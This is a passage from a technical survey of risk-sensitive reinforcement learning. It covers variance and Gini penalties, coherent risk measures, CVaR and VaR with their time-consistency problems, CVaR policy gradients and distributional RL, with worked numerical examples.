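Randomizing can also help when the problem limits the variance. In another of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. With a variance limit of 1/2, the only deterministic policy allowed is to take the first action. Taking the second with probability 0.29 raises the mean to 0.29 and just meets the limit. Kawai and Katoh had studied the long-run version, with a limit on the steady-state variance, in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process* (1987), and found that an optimal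 policy mixes at most two deterministic ones.

Randomizing between policies does not help when the objective penalizes variance instead of limiting it. A random choice between policies has the average of their means and at least the average of their variances, so at least one of the policies must score as well as the mixture. The best policy may still need to remember past rewards.

### The double-sampling problem

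A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate the gradient of the variance from episodes:

∇Var(R) = E[R² ∇ log π] − 2 E[R] E[R ∇ log π]

One episode gives an unbiased estimate of each average, but not of the product in the last term. Using the same R in both factors estimates 2E[R² ∇ log π] instead, so the whole estimate becomes −R² ∇ log π, which on average is the gradient of −E[R²]. A learner that subtracts c times this estimate would therefore increase the squared return, which is risk-seeking when returns are positive. Double sampling removes the bias by estimating E[R] from one episode and E[R ∇ log π] from an independent one.

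Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, say that this requires a simulator able to draw two next states for the same state and action. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, reply that running more episodes is enough. Luo and colleagues are right about the variance of the whole return from a fixed starting state, because every episode begins in that state. The objection does apply to a squared expectation at a state partway through an episode, because the learner would have to return to exactly that state and try again. Ordinary environments don't allow this, but fine-tuning can sample any number of responses to the same prompt.

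Tamar and colleagues avoid the second episode with a running estimate m of the mean return. For a simple penalty, the updates after each episode are

m ← m + a(R − m)

θ ← θ + b [R − c(R² − 2mR)] ∇ log π

The step size b shrinks faster than a, so the policy barely changes while m approaches the policy's mean. Their full algorithm also tracks the variance and penalizes only the amount above a limit. They proved that it converges to a local optimum. In a simulated portfolio, limiting the variance produced a less risky policy with a lower gain.

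Another of their examples shows that a local optimum can be poor. The policy chooses +1 or −1 twice. Always choosing +1 gives a total of 2, and always choosing −1 gives −2, both with no variance. If c = 1 and the policy always chooses −1, giving +1 a small probability ε at one step raises the mean by 2ε but the variance by about 4ε. The score falls, so gradient ascent stays at −2. All the randomness here comes from the policy, as in single-turn fine-tuning, where a right-or-wrong reward has variance p(1 − p) if the policy is right with probability p.

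Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013) handled discounted returns with an actor-critic that estimates gradients by perturbing the policy's parameters. They added a third, slower timescale to adjust the penalty until the variance meets its limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) compares such schemes to nested loops, where the policy learns in the inner loop and the penalty changes in the outer one.

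Liu and colleagues object that these step sizes are hard to tune and that the convergence proofs say nothing about a finite number of episodes. Their alternative starts from the identity

z² = max_y (2zy − y²)

which holds because (z − y)² is never negative. Setting z = E[R] + 1/(2c) turns the problem into maximizing

2y(E[R] + 1/(2c)) − y² − E[R²]

over the policy and y together. With y fixed, no product of averages remains, so one episode is enough. The algorithm moves y towards R + 1/(2c), then moves the policy along (2yR − R²) ∇ log π.

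The weight 2yR − R² equals y² − (R − y)², where y² acts only as a baseline. The policy therefore learns to bring its return close to y, which settles at 1/(2c) above the mean. This is also the limit beyond which monotonicity can fail, and the algorithm penalizes a return above it as much as one equally far below.

Liu and colleagues proved that, after n episodes with suitable constant step sizes, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen iteration is of order 1/√n. This bounds the time needed to get near a stationary point, which need not be a good policy. They tested the method on three financial problems, with these mean returns (standard deviations in brackets):

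| Method | Portfolio | American-style option | Optimal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 29.170 (1.177) | 0.2477 (0.00922) | −1.4769 (0.00754) |
| Tamar and colleagues | 28.575 (0.857) | 0.2240 (0.00694) | −2.8553 (0.00415) |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.754 (0.325) | 0.2478 (0.00482) | −1.4767 (0.00456) |

The new method reduced the spread of returns without lowering their mean. In the portfolio problem its mean was higher than that of the ordinary policy gradient, which maximizes only the mean. The ordinary method can't have reached its optimum there, so some of the gain probably comes from better optimization rather than from the criterion.

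### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues proposed replacing the variance altogether. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns of two independent episodes, the variance is ½E[(R₁ − R₂)²], and the Gini deviation is

D(R) = ½E[|R₁ − R₂|]

Their main reason for preferring Gini deviation to variance is that variance does not scale in proportion to rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the mean and the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance, so a variance penalty with the same weight c can favor a different policy. The variance gradient also contains squared returns, which make its estimates very sensitive to large rewards.

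The change also helps with monotonicity. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference, so E[R] − D(R) is the expected return of the worse of two episodes. For c between 0 and 1, the mean minus cD(R) is a weighted average of that value and the mean, neither of which can fall when returns rise. With c = 1, the even chance of 0 or 4 now scores 1, above the sure 0. For c above 1, the criterion can violate monotonicity again. At c = 3, the same gamble scores −1, below the sure 0.

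To estimate the gradient, Luo and colleagues sort the returns of n episodes and weight each episode by the gaps between the sorted values. They compared this method with several variance-based ones, first in a maze where each move gives a reward of −1. The shortest path crosses a cell with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, whose mean is −1, and a slightly longer path avoids it. When the reward at the goal was 20, a variance method with double sampling performed well. When it was 40, that method and those of Tamar and Liu performed worse, although the safe path's return still had no variance.

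A method that penalizes per-step variance found the safe path when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40. It applies the same identity to the per-step mean y and replaces each reward r with r − cr² + 2cry. Suppose c = 0.1 and y = −1, as it is while the learner is still failing to reach the goal. The reward for an ordinary move then becomes −0.9, so wandering until the 100-move limit gives a total of about −90. A goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, which is still better than wandering. A goal reward of 40 becomes 40 − 160 − 8 = −128, which is worse, so the learner does better by avoiding the goal.

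In a lunar-landing task, Luo and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward for landing on the right. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often. On three simulated robots with noisy regions, it earned more reward than the other total-return methods and spent less time in those regions, though the per-step method also learned to avoid them.

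Luo and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the sensitivity to scale, so the results are better evidence that the Gini method is easier to train than that it defines risk better. The Gini method also needs a batch of episodes for every update (50 in the maze, 10 to 30 in the other tasks), while the methods of Tamar and Liu update after each episode.

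## Tail risk measures and time consistency, from 1999

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) listed properties that a reasonable risk measure should have and asked which formulas have them, whereas researchers had chosen the exponential utility and the variance penalty before studying their properties. Their subject was the capital that a financial institution should hold against losses, and Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, credit them with starting the axiomatic study of that question. The axioms concern a single evaluation of a single return, and most of the risk measures that satisfy them are not time-consistent, which makes them difficult to use in sequential decisions.

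### Coherent risk measures

For returns, a risk measure ρ is coherent if it is monotone and has three further properties:

- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for any sure amount m.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for any c ≥ 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Most of the finance literature measures losses, which reverses the last inequality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) use a portfolio to explain the last two properties: doubling a position doubles its risk, and diversifying reduces risk.

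A variance penalty is therefore not coherent, but the mean minus c times the Gini deviation is coherent when c is between 0 and 1. The entropic criterion fails positive homogeneity, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling λ and then doubling the result. At λ = −1, an even chance of 5 or nothing is worth 0.686, and an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 0.693.

Risk may grow faster than the size of a position, as Coache and Jaimungal note, so later authors replaced the last two axioms with a weaker one. It requires a mixture wX + (1 − w)Y to be worth at least wρ(X) + (1 − w)ρ(Y). The result is called a convex risk measure, a name that fits losses, for which the inequality is reversed. The entropic criterion with negative λ is convex in this sense but not coherent.

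### CVaR and its threshold

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is a quantile, the largest number z such that the return falls below z with probability at most α. Unlike CVaR at the same level, VaR doesn't depend on how far below z the worst returns fall, and it isn't coherent.

Suppose that each of two independent loans returns 5 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 5, because its probability of default is below α. At least one loan defaults with probability 0.078, which is above α, so the pair has a VaR of −95, compared with 10 for the sum of the separate values. VaR therefore penalizes spreading money over two loans. CVaR is −79 for each loan and about −98 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −158.

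Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) found a formula for CVaR that doesn't require sorting the returns:

CVaR_α(R) = max_η { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The number η is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. Raising η by a small amount d raises the first term by d and the average shortfall by d times P(R < η). This increases the formula's value as long as P(R < η) is less than α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. At that threshold, the formula gives the mean of the worst α fraction of outcomes.

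If the outcome is 0 or 6 with equal probability and α = 0.75, the worst three quarters of outcomes are all the zeros and half of the sixes, with a mean of 2. The formula gives the same value, since the best threshold is 6 and 6 − 3/0.75 = 2.

Like the entropic criterion, CVaR can be written in terms of an adversary. It is the lowest mean of R the adversary can produce by choosing a distribution q that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its true probability. This limit replaces the KL penalty in the entropic form. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, state more generally that, under a mild continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it is the worst mean over some fixed set of distributions.

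### A choice that reverses

Suppose a decision-maker uses CVaR at α = 0.5 and tosses a fair coin. Heads pays 10. After tails, the decision-maker chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 6.

Before the toss, a plan to take the sure 2 gives a return of 10 or 2 with equal probability, so the worst half of its outcomes has a mean of 2. A plan to gamble gives 10 with probability 0.5, and 0 and 6 with probability 0.25 each. Its worst half consists of the zeros and sixes, with a mean of 3, so the gamble is the better plan.

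After tails, the same rule selects the sure payment. The worst half of the gamble is now the outcome 0, so the gamble is worth 0 and the sure payment is worth 2. A decision-maker who planned to gamble will want to switch, even though the plan already allowed for tails.

The reversal occurs because the tail fraction applies to a different set of outcomes after tails. At the start, the worst half of all outcomes is the tails branch, so only the mean of that branch matters. After tails, the rule counts only the worst half of that branch, which was the worst quarter of the original outcomes.

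CVaR can also be stricter before the toss than after it. Suppose that heads now leads to a return of −10 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise, and tails leads to a sure 0. CVaR at 0.5 is 0 after either result, but −2.5 before the toss, because the worst half of the outcomes consists of every −10 and some of the zeros. Of the weaker versions of time consistency that Acciaio and Penner list, one of the weakest requires a position to be acceptable today if it will be acceptable tomorrow in every case. If acceptable means a value of at least 0, CVaR violates this requirement.

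### Commitment, extra state and nested risk

The simplest response is to choose a plan at the start and follow it. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) calls this a precommitted policy and reports the argument that such objectives are easier to specify and closer to what people mean by an acceptable final outcome. The drawback is that someone has to carry out a decision that, when the time comes, looks wrong by the original criterion. This may be hard for an investor but is easier for a program, which can store the policy and run it without re-optimizing.

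Commitment doesn't by itself provide a way to compute the plan. The best action after tails depends on what heads would have paid, so the ordinary backward calculation fails. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) solved this problem by adding information to the state. Uğurlu (2018), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, restates their method for costs. For rewards, it begins by exchanging two maximizations:

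max_π CVaR_α(R) = max_η { η − (1/α) min_π E[max(η − R, 0)] }

With η fixed, the inner problem is to minimize an ordinary expectation. The only fact about the past that matters is the remaining threshold z, which is η minus the rewards received so far. If D_t(s,z) is the smallest expected final shortfall from state s, then

D_t(s,z) = min_a Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) D_{t+1}(s', z − r(s,a))

and D = max(z,0) at the end. This is a standard backward recursion with one extra state variable. An outer search then finds the best η.

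In the coin example, the choice after tails depends on the threshold:

| η | Shortfall after tails, sure 2 | Average shortfall after tails, gamble | Better choice | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Sure 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Sure 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Gamble | 2.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | Gamble | 3 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | Gamble | 1 |

The maximum is 3, reached at any η from 6 to 10, and the corresponding plan is to gamble. The stored threshold preserves this plan after tails. A decision-maker who chose a new η at that point would still switch to the sure 2, so the method provides a way to compute and carry out a commitment but does not remove the need for one.

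This approach adds a continuous variable, which makes the problem larger even when the original MDP has few states. The outer search can also miss the best threshold, because the formula is concave in η for a fixed policy but may not be after choosing the best policy for each η. In the example, the value stays at 2 for thresholds between 2 and 4 before rising again, so a local search that starts in that range may stop there. Uğurlu handles the infinite-horizon problem by using a heuristic to fix the threshold in advance. This simplifies the calculation, but fixing η at 3 in the example would lead to the wrong plan.

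The third response is to change the objective. Ruszczyński (2010) applied a one-step risk measure σ at each step to the value of the next state:

V_t(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + σ(V_{t+1}(s')) }

With σ equal to CVaR at 0.5, the gamble after tails is worth 0 and the sure payment is worth 2, so the decision-maker takes the sure payment. The value before the toss is the worst half of 10 and 2, which is 2. No reversal can occur, because the initial evaluation uses only the values that the later evaluations will produce.

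Bäuerle and Glauner proved that, under suitable conditions, such a problem has a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With discounting, an infinite horizon and coherent one-step measures, the same decision rule is optimal at every step. They also connected the method to robust MDPs, in which an adversary can choose the transition probabilities from a given set at every step. Chow and Pavone (2015) note in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* that Ruszczyński proved the converse result that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure is a composition of one-step measures.

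The drawback is that the nested measure is not law invariant. The plan to gamble has a nested value of 0, because the gamble is worth 0 after tails and the worst half of 10 and 0 is 0. A single draw that gave 10, 6 or 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would be worth 3. The two returns have the same distribution and differ only in whether the decision-maker learns the result in one stage or two.

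Applying the risk measure at every step can also make the result very cautious. If each of ten fair coins pays 1 for heads, the static CVaR of the total at α = 0.5 is about 3.77. The nested value is 0, the total when all ten coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Haskell and colleagues cite earlier work that criticizes nested measures as overly conservative and hard to interpret and justify.

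Chow and Pavone object in turn that a static measure can misjudge risk that develops over several periods. The disagreement is partly about what the decision-maker cares about. A fund that has to stay solvent every quarter has more reason to evaluate risk at every stage than someone who sees only the final total.

### The entropic criterion is the only exception

The entropic criterion avoids this trade-off because its value depends only on the distribution of the total return and its recursion is time-consistent. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved, for an infinite horizon, that essentially no other risk measure has both properties. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves a version that needs only two periods.

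Let ρ_t(R) be the value of the final return R given the information at time t. The theorem has these conditions:

- Every ρ_t is monotone, adding an amount known at time t raises the value by that amount, and a return of 0 has a value of 0.
- The measure is relevant: a positive chance of losing something, with no chance of a gain, has a negative value at the start.
- The measure is time-consistent: ρ_t(R) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(R)) at every step.
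- The initial value ρ_0(R) depends only on the distribution of R.
- There are at least two periods, and each brings a new, continuously distributed random number. The measure must assign a value to every bounded return that depends on these numbers.

Then there is a single λ such that, at every time t,

ρ_t(R) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR) | information at time t]

The family includes two limits, the mean at λ = 0 and the worst possible return at λ = −∞. The relevance condition rules out the limit at λ = +∞, the best possible return, because a small chance of a loss leaves the best case unchanged. Finite positive values of λ are allowed because this version of the theorem doesn't assume convexity. Adding convexity leaves only λ ≤ 0, including the worst case, and adding coherence leaves only the mean and the worst case.

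CVaR with α strictly between 0 and 1 is coherent, relevant and law-invariant. If it is the initial evaluation, no choice of later evaluations satisfies the theorem's conditions, including CVaR at other levels of α. However, the theorem concerns rules that cover every bounded return in a rich setting, so CVaR may never produce a reversal in a particular decision problem.

The two-period proof first shows that irrelevant news can't change a gamble's value. Suppose a gamble Y is settled in the second period, independently of the first, but its value after the first period is sometimes at least b and sometimes at most a, with a < b. Choose two equally likely first-period events, one from the high-value cases and one from the low-value cases. One contract pays Y − a if the high-value event occurs and nothing otherwise, and a second contract does the same for the low-value event. The contracts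 have the same distribution, so law invariance gives them the same initial value. But by time consistency and relevance, the first has a positive value and the second does not. (For returns, relevance requires subtracting b instead of a, which makes the first contract's value nonnegative and the second's negative.) This contradiction means that Y has the same value after the first period as before it.

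This makes it possible to simplify a two-stage lottery in which the first period selects lottery i with probability p_i and the second period draws from it. Each lottery has the same certainty equivalent at both times, so replacing every lottery with its certainty equivalent leaves the initial value unchanged. CVaR fails this condition in the coin example, where replacing the gamble with its certainty equivalent of 0 lowers the plan's value from 3 to 0.

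A theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti then shows that, apart from the worst-case limit, a certainty equivalent with this replacement property has the form u⁻¹(E[u(R)]) for some continuous, strictly monotone function u. Adding a sure amount m to every outcome must also add m to the certainty equivalent. This forces u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m), and applying two such additions gives a(m + n) = a(m)a(n). Either a is always 1 and u is linear, or a(m) = exp(λm) and u is exponential. Constant risk sensitivity allowed the same two utilities in 1972, but that result assumed a utility function, whereas this argument derives one.

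Beiglböck and colleagues argue that law invariance in this sense is a strong requirement when information arrives over time. Their alternative, adapted law invariance, requires equal values only for returns that have the same distribution and that the decision-maker learns about in the same way. A prize that depends on today's draw may then differ in value from an equally likely prize that depends on tomorrow's.

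This weaker condition allows many more risk measures. Under relevance and a continuity condition, the time-consistent measures with adapted law invariance are exactly the nested ones whose one-step measures are law-invariant, and these one-step measures can differ from period to period. For example, if the first period uses the mean and the second uses CVaR at 0.5, an even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.5 if it is resolved in the first period and 0 if it is resolved in the second. If the nested measure is also coherent, each one-step measure is the worst value over a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

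### The failed decomposition of CVaR

Bäuerle and Ott's method keeps track of past rewards, whereas Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone (2015) proposed keeping track of a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. A single calculation then seemed to give the best policies for every α at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this method can give the wrong answer.

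The method starts from a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler. If the first step leads to state s with probability p_s, then for a fixed policy

CVaR_α(R) = min_ζ Σ_s ζ_s CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(R | s)

Here ζ_s is the share of the worst α fraction that comes from state s. The shares add up to 1, and no ζ_s can exceed p_s/α. In the coin example, if the plan is to gamble, the worst half of the outcomes all come from tails, so ζ is 1 for tails and the risk level there is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which is why the initial plan is risk-neutral after tails.

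To find the best policy, Chow and co-authors chose the best action for each state and risk level, then minimized over ζ. This swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, because the correct problem is to choose a policy first and then find the worst ζ for it. In the swapped problem, the action can depend on ζ, which can only raise the value.

Hau and colleagues give an example with α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. The second state always pays 10. In the first, a safe action pays 0, and a risky action pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Let ζ be the first state's share of the worst half. The formula inside the minimum then takes these values:

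| ζ | Risky action | Safe action | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest number in its column, −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the best policy is the safe action. The decomposition instead takes the lowest number in the last column, 4, which no policy can achieve. Randomizing doesn't help, because the CVaR of a random choice between two policies is at most the average of their CVaRs.

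The error can affect the policy as well as the value. At ζ = 0.6, both actions in the first state have a CVaR of 0 at the relevant level, so the method treats them as equally good. A program that happened to choose the risky action would get −14 instead of 0. A finer grid of risk levels can't correct this, because the gap remains even when ζ can take any value.

The result contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper and affects several later algorithms built on it, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. The formula can still be used to evaluate a fixed policy. Bäuerle and Ott's method is also unaffected, because it swaps the order of two maximizations. The two groups show little sign of a continuing dispute, since Hau and colleagues thank Chow for comments that inspired their work.

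They found a more serious error in a similar method for entropic value-at-risk, which is the lowest mean that an adversary can produce with a KL divergence of at most log(1/α). A decomposition that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 can overestimate this value even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues give a correct formula for evaluation, but it fails for optimization in the same way as the CVaR formula. A safer approach uses the equivalent form

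max_{λ<0} { (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] − log(1/α)/|λ| }

The exponential-utility recursion finds the best policy for each λ, and an outer search then finds the best λ. As with the threshold η, this only swaps the order of maximizations.

For VaR, a decomposition over risk levels does work. A return is at least z except with probability α if it is possible to divide the allowed failure probability among the states so that each state stays within its share. This gives

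VaR_α(R) = max_ℓ min_s VaR_{ℓ_s}(R | s), with Σ_s p_s ℓ_s ≤ α

where ℓ_s is the failure probability allowed in state s. The outer operation is now a maximum, so it can change places with the maximum over policies without creating a gap. Hau and colleagues also correct an earlier version of this method, which confused the upper and lower quantiles. The difference matters when returns are discrete: for an even chance of 0 or 1 at α = 0.5, the lower quantile is 0 and the upper one is 1.

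VaR is therefore easier to optimize by this method than CVaR, but it isn't coherent and the size of a rare loss doesn't affect it. In the same two-state example at α = 0.3, the risky action has a VaR of 10 and the safe action a VaR of 0. The risky action's VaR would still be 10 if its loss were 5,000 instead of 50.

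## Learning tail criteria from samples, 2014 to 2025

Bäuerle and Ott's threshold method finds the policy with the best static CVaR, but it needs the transition probabilities, and a learning program usually has only sampled episodes. The program can use these episodes to adjust the policy directly, making the worst episodes less likely, or to learn the whole distribution of returns for each action and then choose actions by its lower tail.

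### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient that needs only sampled episodes. Let f be the density of the return under the current policy and ν its α-quantile. Two equations hold for every value of the policy's parameters θ:

∫_{z≤ν} f(z) dz = α

α CVaR_α = ∫_{z≤ν} z f(z) dz

A change in θ alters f and also moves ν. Differentiating both equations gives

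∫_{z≤ν} ∇f dz + f(ν)∇ν = 0

α ∇CVaR_α = ∫_{z≤ν} z ∇f dz + ν f(ν)∇ν

The first line gives f(ν)∇ν = −∫∇f dz. Putting this into the second leaves

α ∇CVaR_α = ∫_{z≤ν} (z − ν) ∇f dz

For whole episodes the formula becomes

∇CVaR_α = (1/α) E[1{R ≤ ν} (R − ν) ∇ log π]

where 1{R ≤ ν} is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for the rest, and log π is again the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula leads to the same result. At the best threshold η = ν, a small change in η has no first-order effect, so only the average shortfall needs differentiating.

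An ordinary policy gradient can subtract any baseline because ∇ log π averages to zero over all episodes, but this isn't true over the tail alone, so here the baseline has to be ν. Suppose a policy change lowers the probability of a tail episode with return R by a small amount d. The tail must still contain a fraction α of all episodes, so episodes with returns near ν fill the gap, and CVaR rises by d(ν − R)/α. The weights R − ν are all zero or negative, so training discourages tail episodes, the worst ones most.

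Leaving out the subtraction can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the return is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and α = 0.5. Raising θ shifts all returns equally, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the formula gives 1 − θ√(2/π), which is negative when θ exceeds about 1.25. Above that value, most tail returns are positive, so their episodes get positive weights and become more likely. Tamar and colleagues use this example, but a sign error in their appendix puts the reversal at θ below −1.25.

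### Bias from the estimated quantile

The learner doesn't know ν. It sorts the returns of N episodes, takes the one at position αN (rounded up) as a threshold v, and computes

(1/(αN)) Σ_{R_i≤v} (R_i − v) ∇ log π(episode i)

Using v in place of ν puts some episodes near the threshold on the wrong side of it, but this matters little because their weights are close to zero. It also makes the estimator subtract a slightly wrong number from every tail return. That error is typically about √(α(1 − α)/N)/f(ν), where f is the density of returns, so it is large when few returns fall near the quantile. From this, Tamar and colleagues proved that the bias is at most of order 1/√N for bounded, continuous returns with positive density at ν.

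The bias can be much smaller than this bound. In the normal example it can be calculated exactly, because a normal variable with mean θ and variance 1 satisfies E[(R − θ)g(R)] = E[g′(R)]. The weight R_i − v has slope 1 for every tail episode except the one that sets the threshold, whose weight is always zero. If αN is a whole number k, the average estimate is therefore (k − 1)/k times the true gradient. With α = 0.05, the average estimate is 2% too small for a batch of 1,000 episodes and 50% too small for a batch of 40. When αN is 1 or less, as in a batch of 20, the estimate is always zero for any distribution, because the lowest return is its own threshold.

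Tamar and colleagues also proved that gradient ascent with this estimator converges to a local optimum if the batch keeps growing so that the bias disappears. The growth can be slow. With a step size of 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough.

They tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. Waiting to clear four lines scores more per line but lets the stack grow. From the same partly trained policy, they ran ordinary policy gradient and the CVaR version with α = 0.05 and N = 1,000. The CVaR version ended with a lower mean score and a higher CVaR. Its policy was less likely to create deep one-column gaps, which can bring a high score when filled but raise the stack until then.

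In a further test, with α = 0.01 and N = 200, they changed the simulator to produce bad episodes more often and reweighted the results to correct for this. This made learning more than twice as fast. Without the change, each batch had only two episodes in its tail, one of which set the threshold and so had a weight of zero.

### Discarded episodes and blindness to success

At α = 0.05, the estimator ignores 95% of the episodes it samples. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calculates that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, if the error in the estimated quantile were negligible. Ordinary sampling thus needs about 1/α times as many episodes for the same precision, or 20 times as many at α = 0.05.

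A more serious problem arises when many returns are equal. Tamar and colleagues had assumed continuous returns. They considered discrete returns an issue of little practical importance and suggested adding a little noise to them. Greenberg and colleagues found that equal returns can stop learning altogether. If the lowest returns are all the same and make up more than a fraction α of the distribution, every episode's return is either above the threshold or equal to it, so all the weights are zero. Adding a little noise would only replace the zeros with weights as small as the noise.

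For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure and succeeds 10% of the time. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0 and stays there until the failure rate falls below 5%. Until then, successful episodes don't affect the update, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

They also bounded the chance of escaping by luck. Suppose that the lowest fraction β of a policy's returns are identical, with β > α. A nonzero update requires a batch with so few of these returns that its own α-quantile lies above them. The probability of getting one within n updates is at most

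n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of an escape by luck is below 10⁻⁷ over a million updates. Larger batches make such an escape even less likely, because they make the sample quantile more accurate.

Their remedy is to start with the mean and increase the risk aversion gradually. At update m of M, the learner uses the level

α_m = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(0.8M))

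which falls steadily from 1 to α over the first 80% of training and then stays there. Early on, the optimizer can therefore learn from successful episodes. Chaudhary and colleagues later adapted this schedule to language models.

The schedule makes the learner less risk-averse while its policy is still forming. To offset this, Greenberg and colleagues combined it with a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often. The sampler requires some control over the environment, such as choosing the roads on which a self-driving car trains. Each episode has a weight that corrects for the oversampling, and exact weights would leave the average update unchanged. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which probably contributes to the extra caution.

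Their main test was a maze with a reward of 16 at the goal and a penalty of 1 per step, up to 32. The short route crosses an area that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32, which lowers the short route's return by 6.4 on average. The short route still has the best mean return, but a longer one has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent failed to learn the long route, although it took that route in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. At most updates, the agent had wandered until the step limit in all of the worst episodes, for a return of −32 in each, so the gradient was zero. Using the sampler without the schedule had the same problem, and using the schedule without the sampler led to the short route. The agent learned the long route only when both were used.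 Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy didn't solve the problem either, because that policy already preferred the short route.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost at α = 0.01 by 28% relative to the alternatives. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than a risk-neutral learner even on CVaR. In the last test, the agent had to allocate servers to handle user requests. The standard method kept eight running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more at peaks.

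*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists the discarded episodes and the vanishing gradient as the main limits of the method. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. According to the 2026 paper, the mixture works mainly when the risk-neutral and risk-averse choices agree in most states.

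### Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns for each state and action, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates only the mean. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made it a general method. Earlier work had used return distributions for specific purposes such as risk-sensitive control. Let G(s,a) be the random discounted return after taking action a in state s. For a fixed policy,

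G(s,a) has the same distribution as r + γG(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Starting from any guess with finite moments, repeated use of this equation converges to the true distribution. The proof measures the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average difference between their quantiles at the same level. Adding r doesn't change this distance, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Some other measures, such as the KL divergence, need not shrink. If one guess is a sure 0 and another a sure 1, discounting turns them into 0 and γ. The Wasserstein distance shrinks from 1 to γ, but the KL divergence is infinite before and after.

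Learning is less stable when the policy changes along with the estimates. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one action gives a sure 0, and another, slightly better on average, gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. An error of 2ε in the second action's estimated returns makes the first look better. The estimate for the preceding state then changes from two widely separated outcomes to a sure 0, which is a distance of 1 from the correct distribution. The means still converge, but the distributions may not, so tail estimates taken from them may be unreliable.

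C51 learns a probability for each of 51 fixed, evenly spaced returns. Given a sampled transition, it takes the estimated return distribution for the next action with the highest mean, multiplies the returns by the discount factor γ and adds the reward r. The resulting returns usually fall between the fixed values, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest values. If the fixed values are whole numbers, for instance, a guaranteed return of 2.3 becomes a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 3. The split preserves the mean but adds variance. The network then learns to predict the resulting probabilities.

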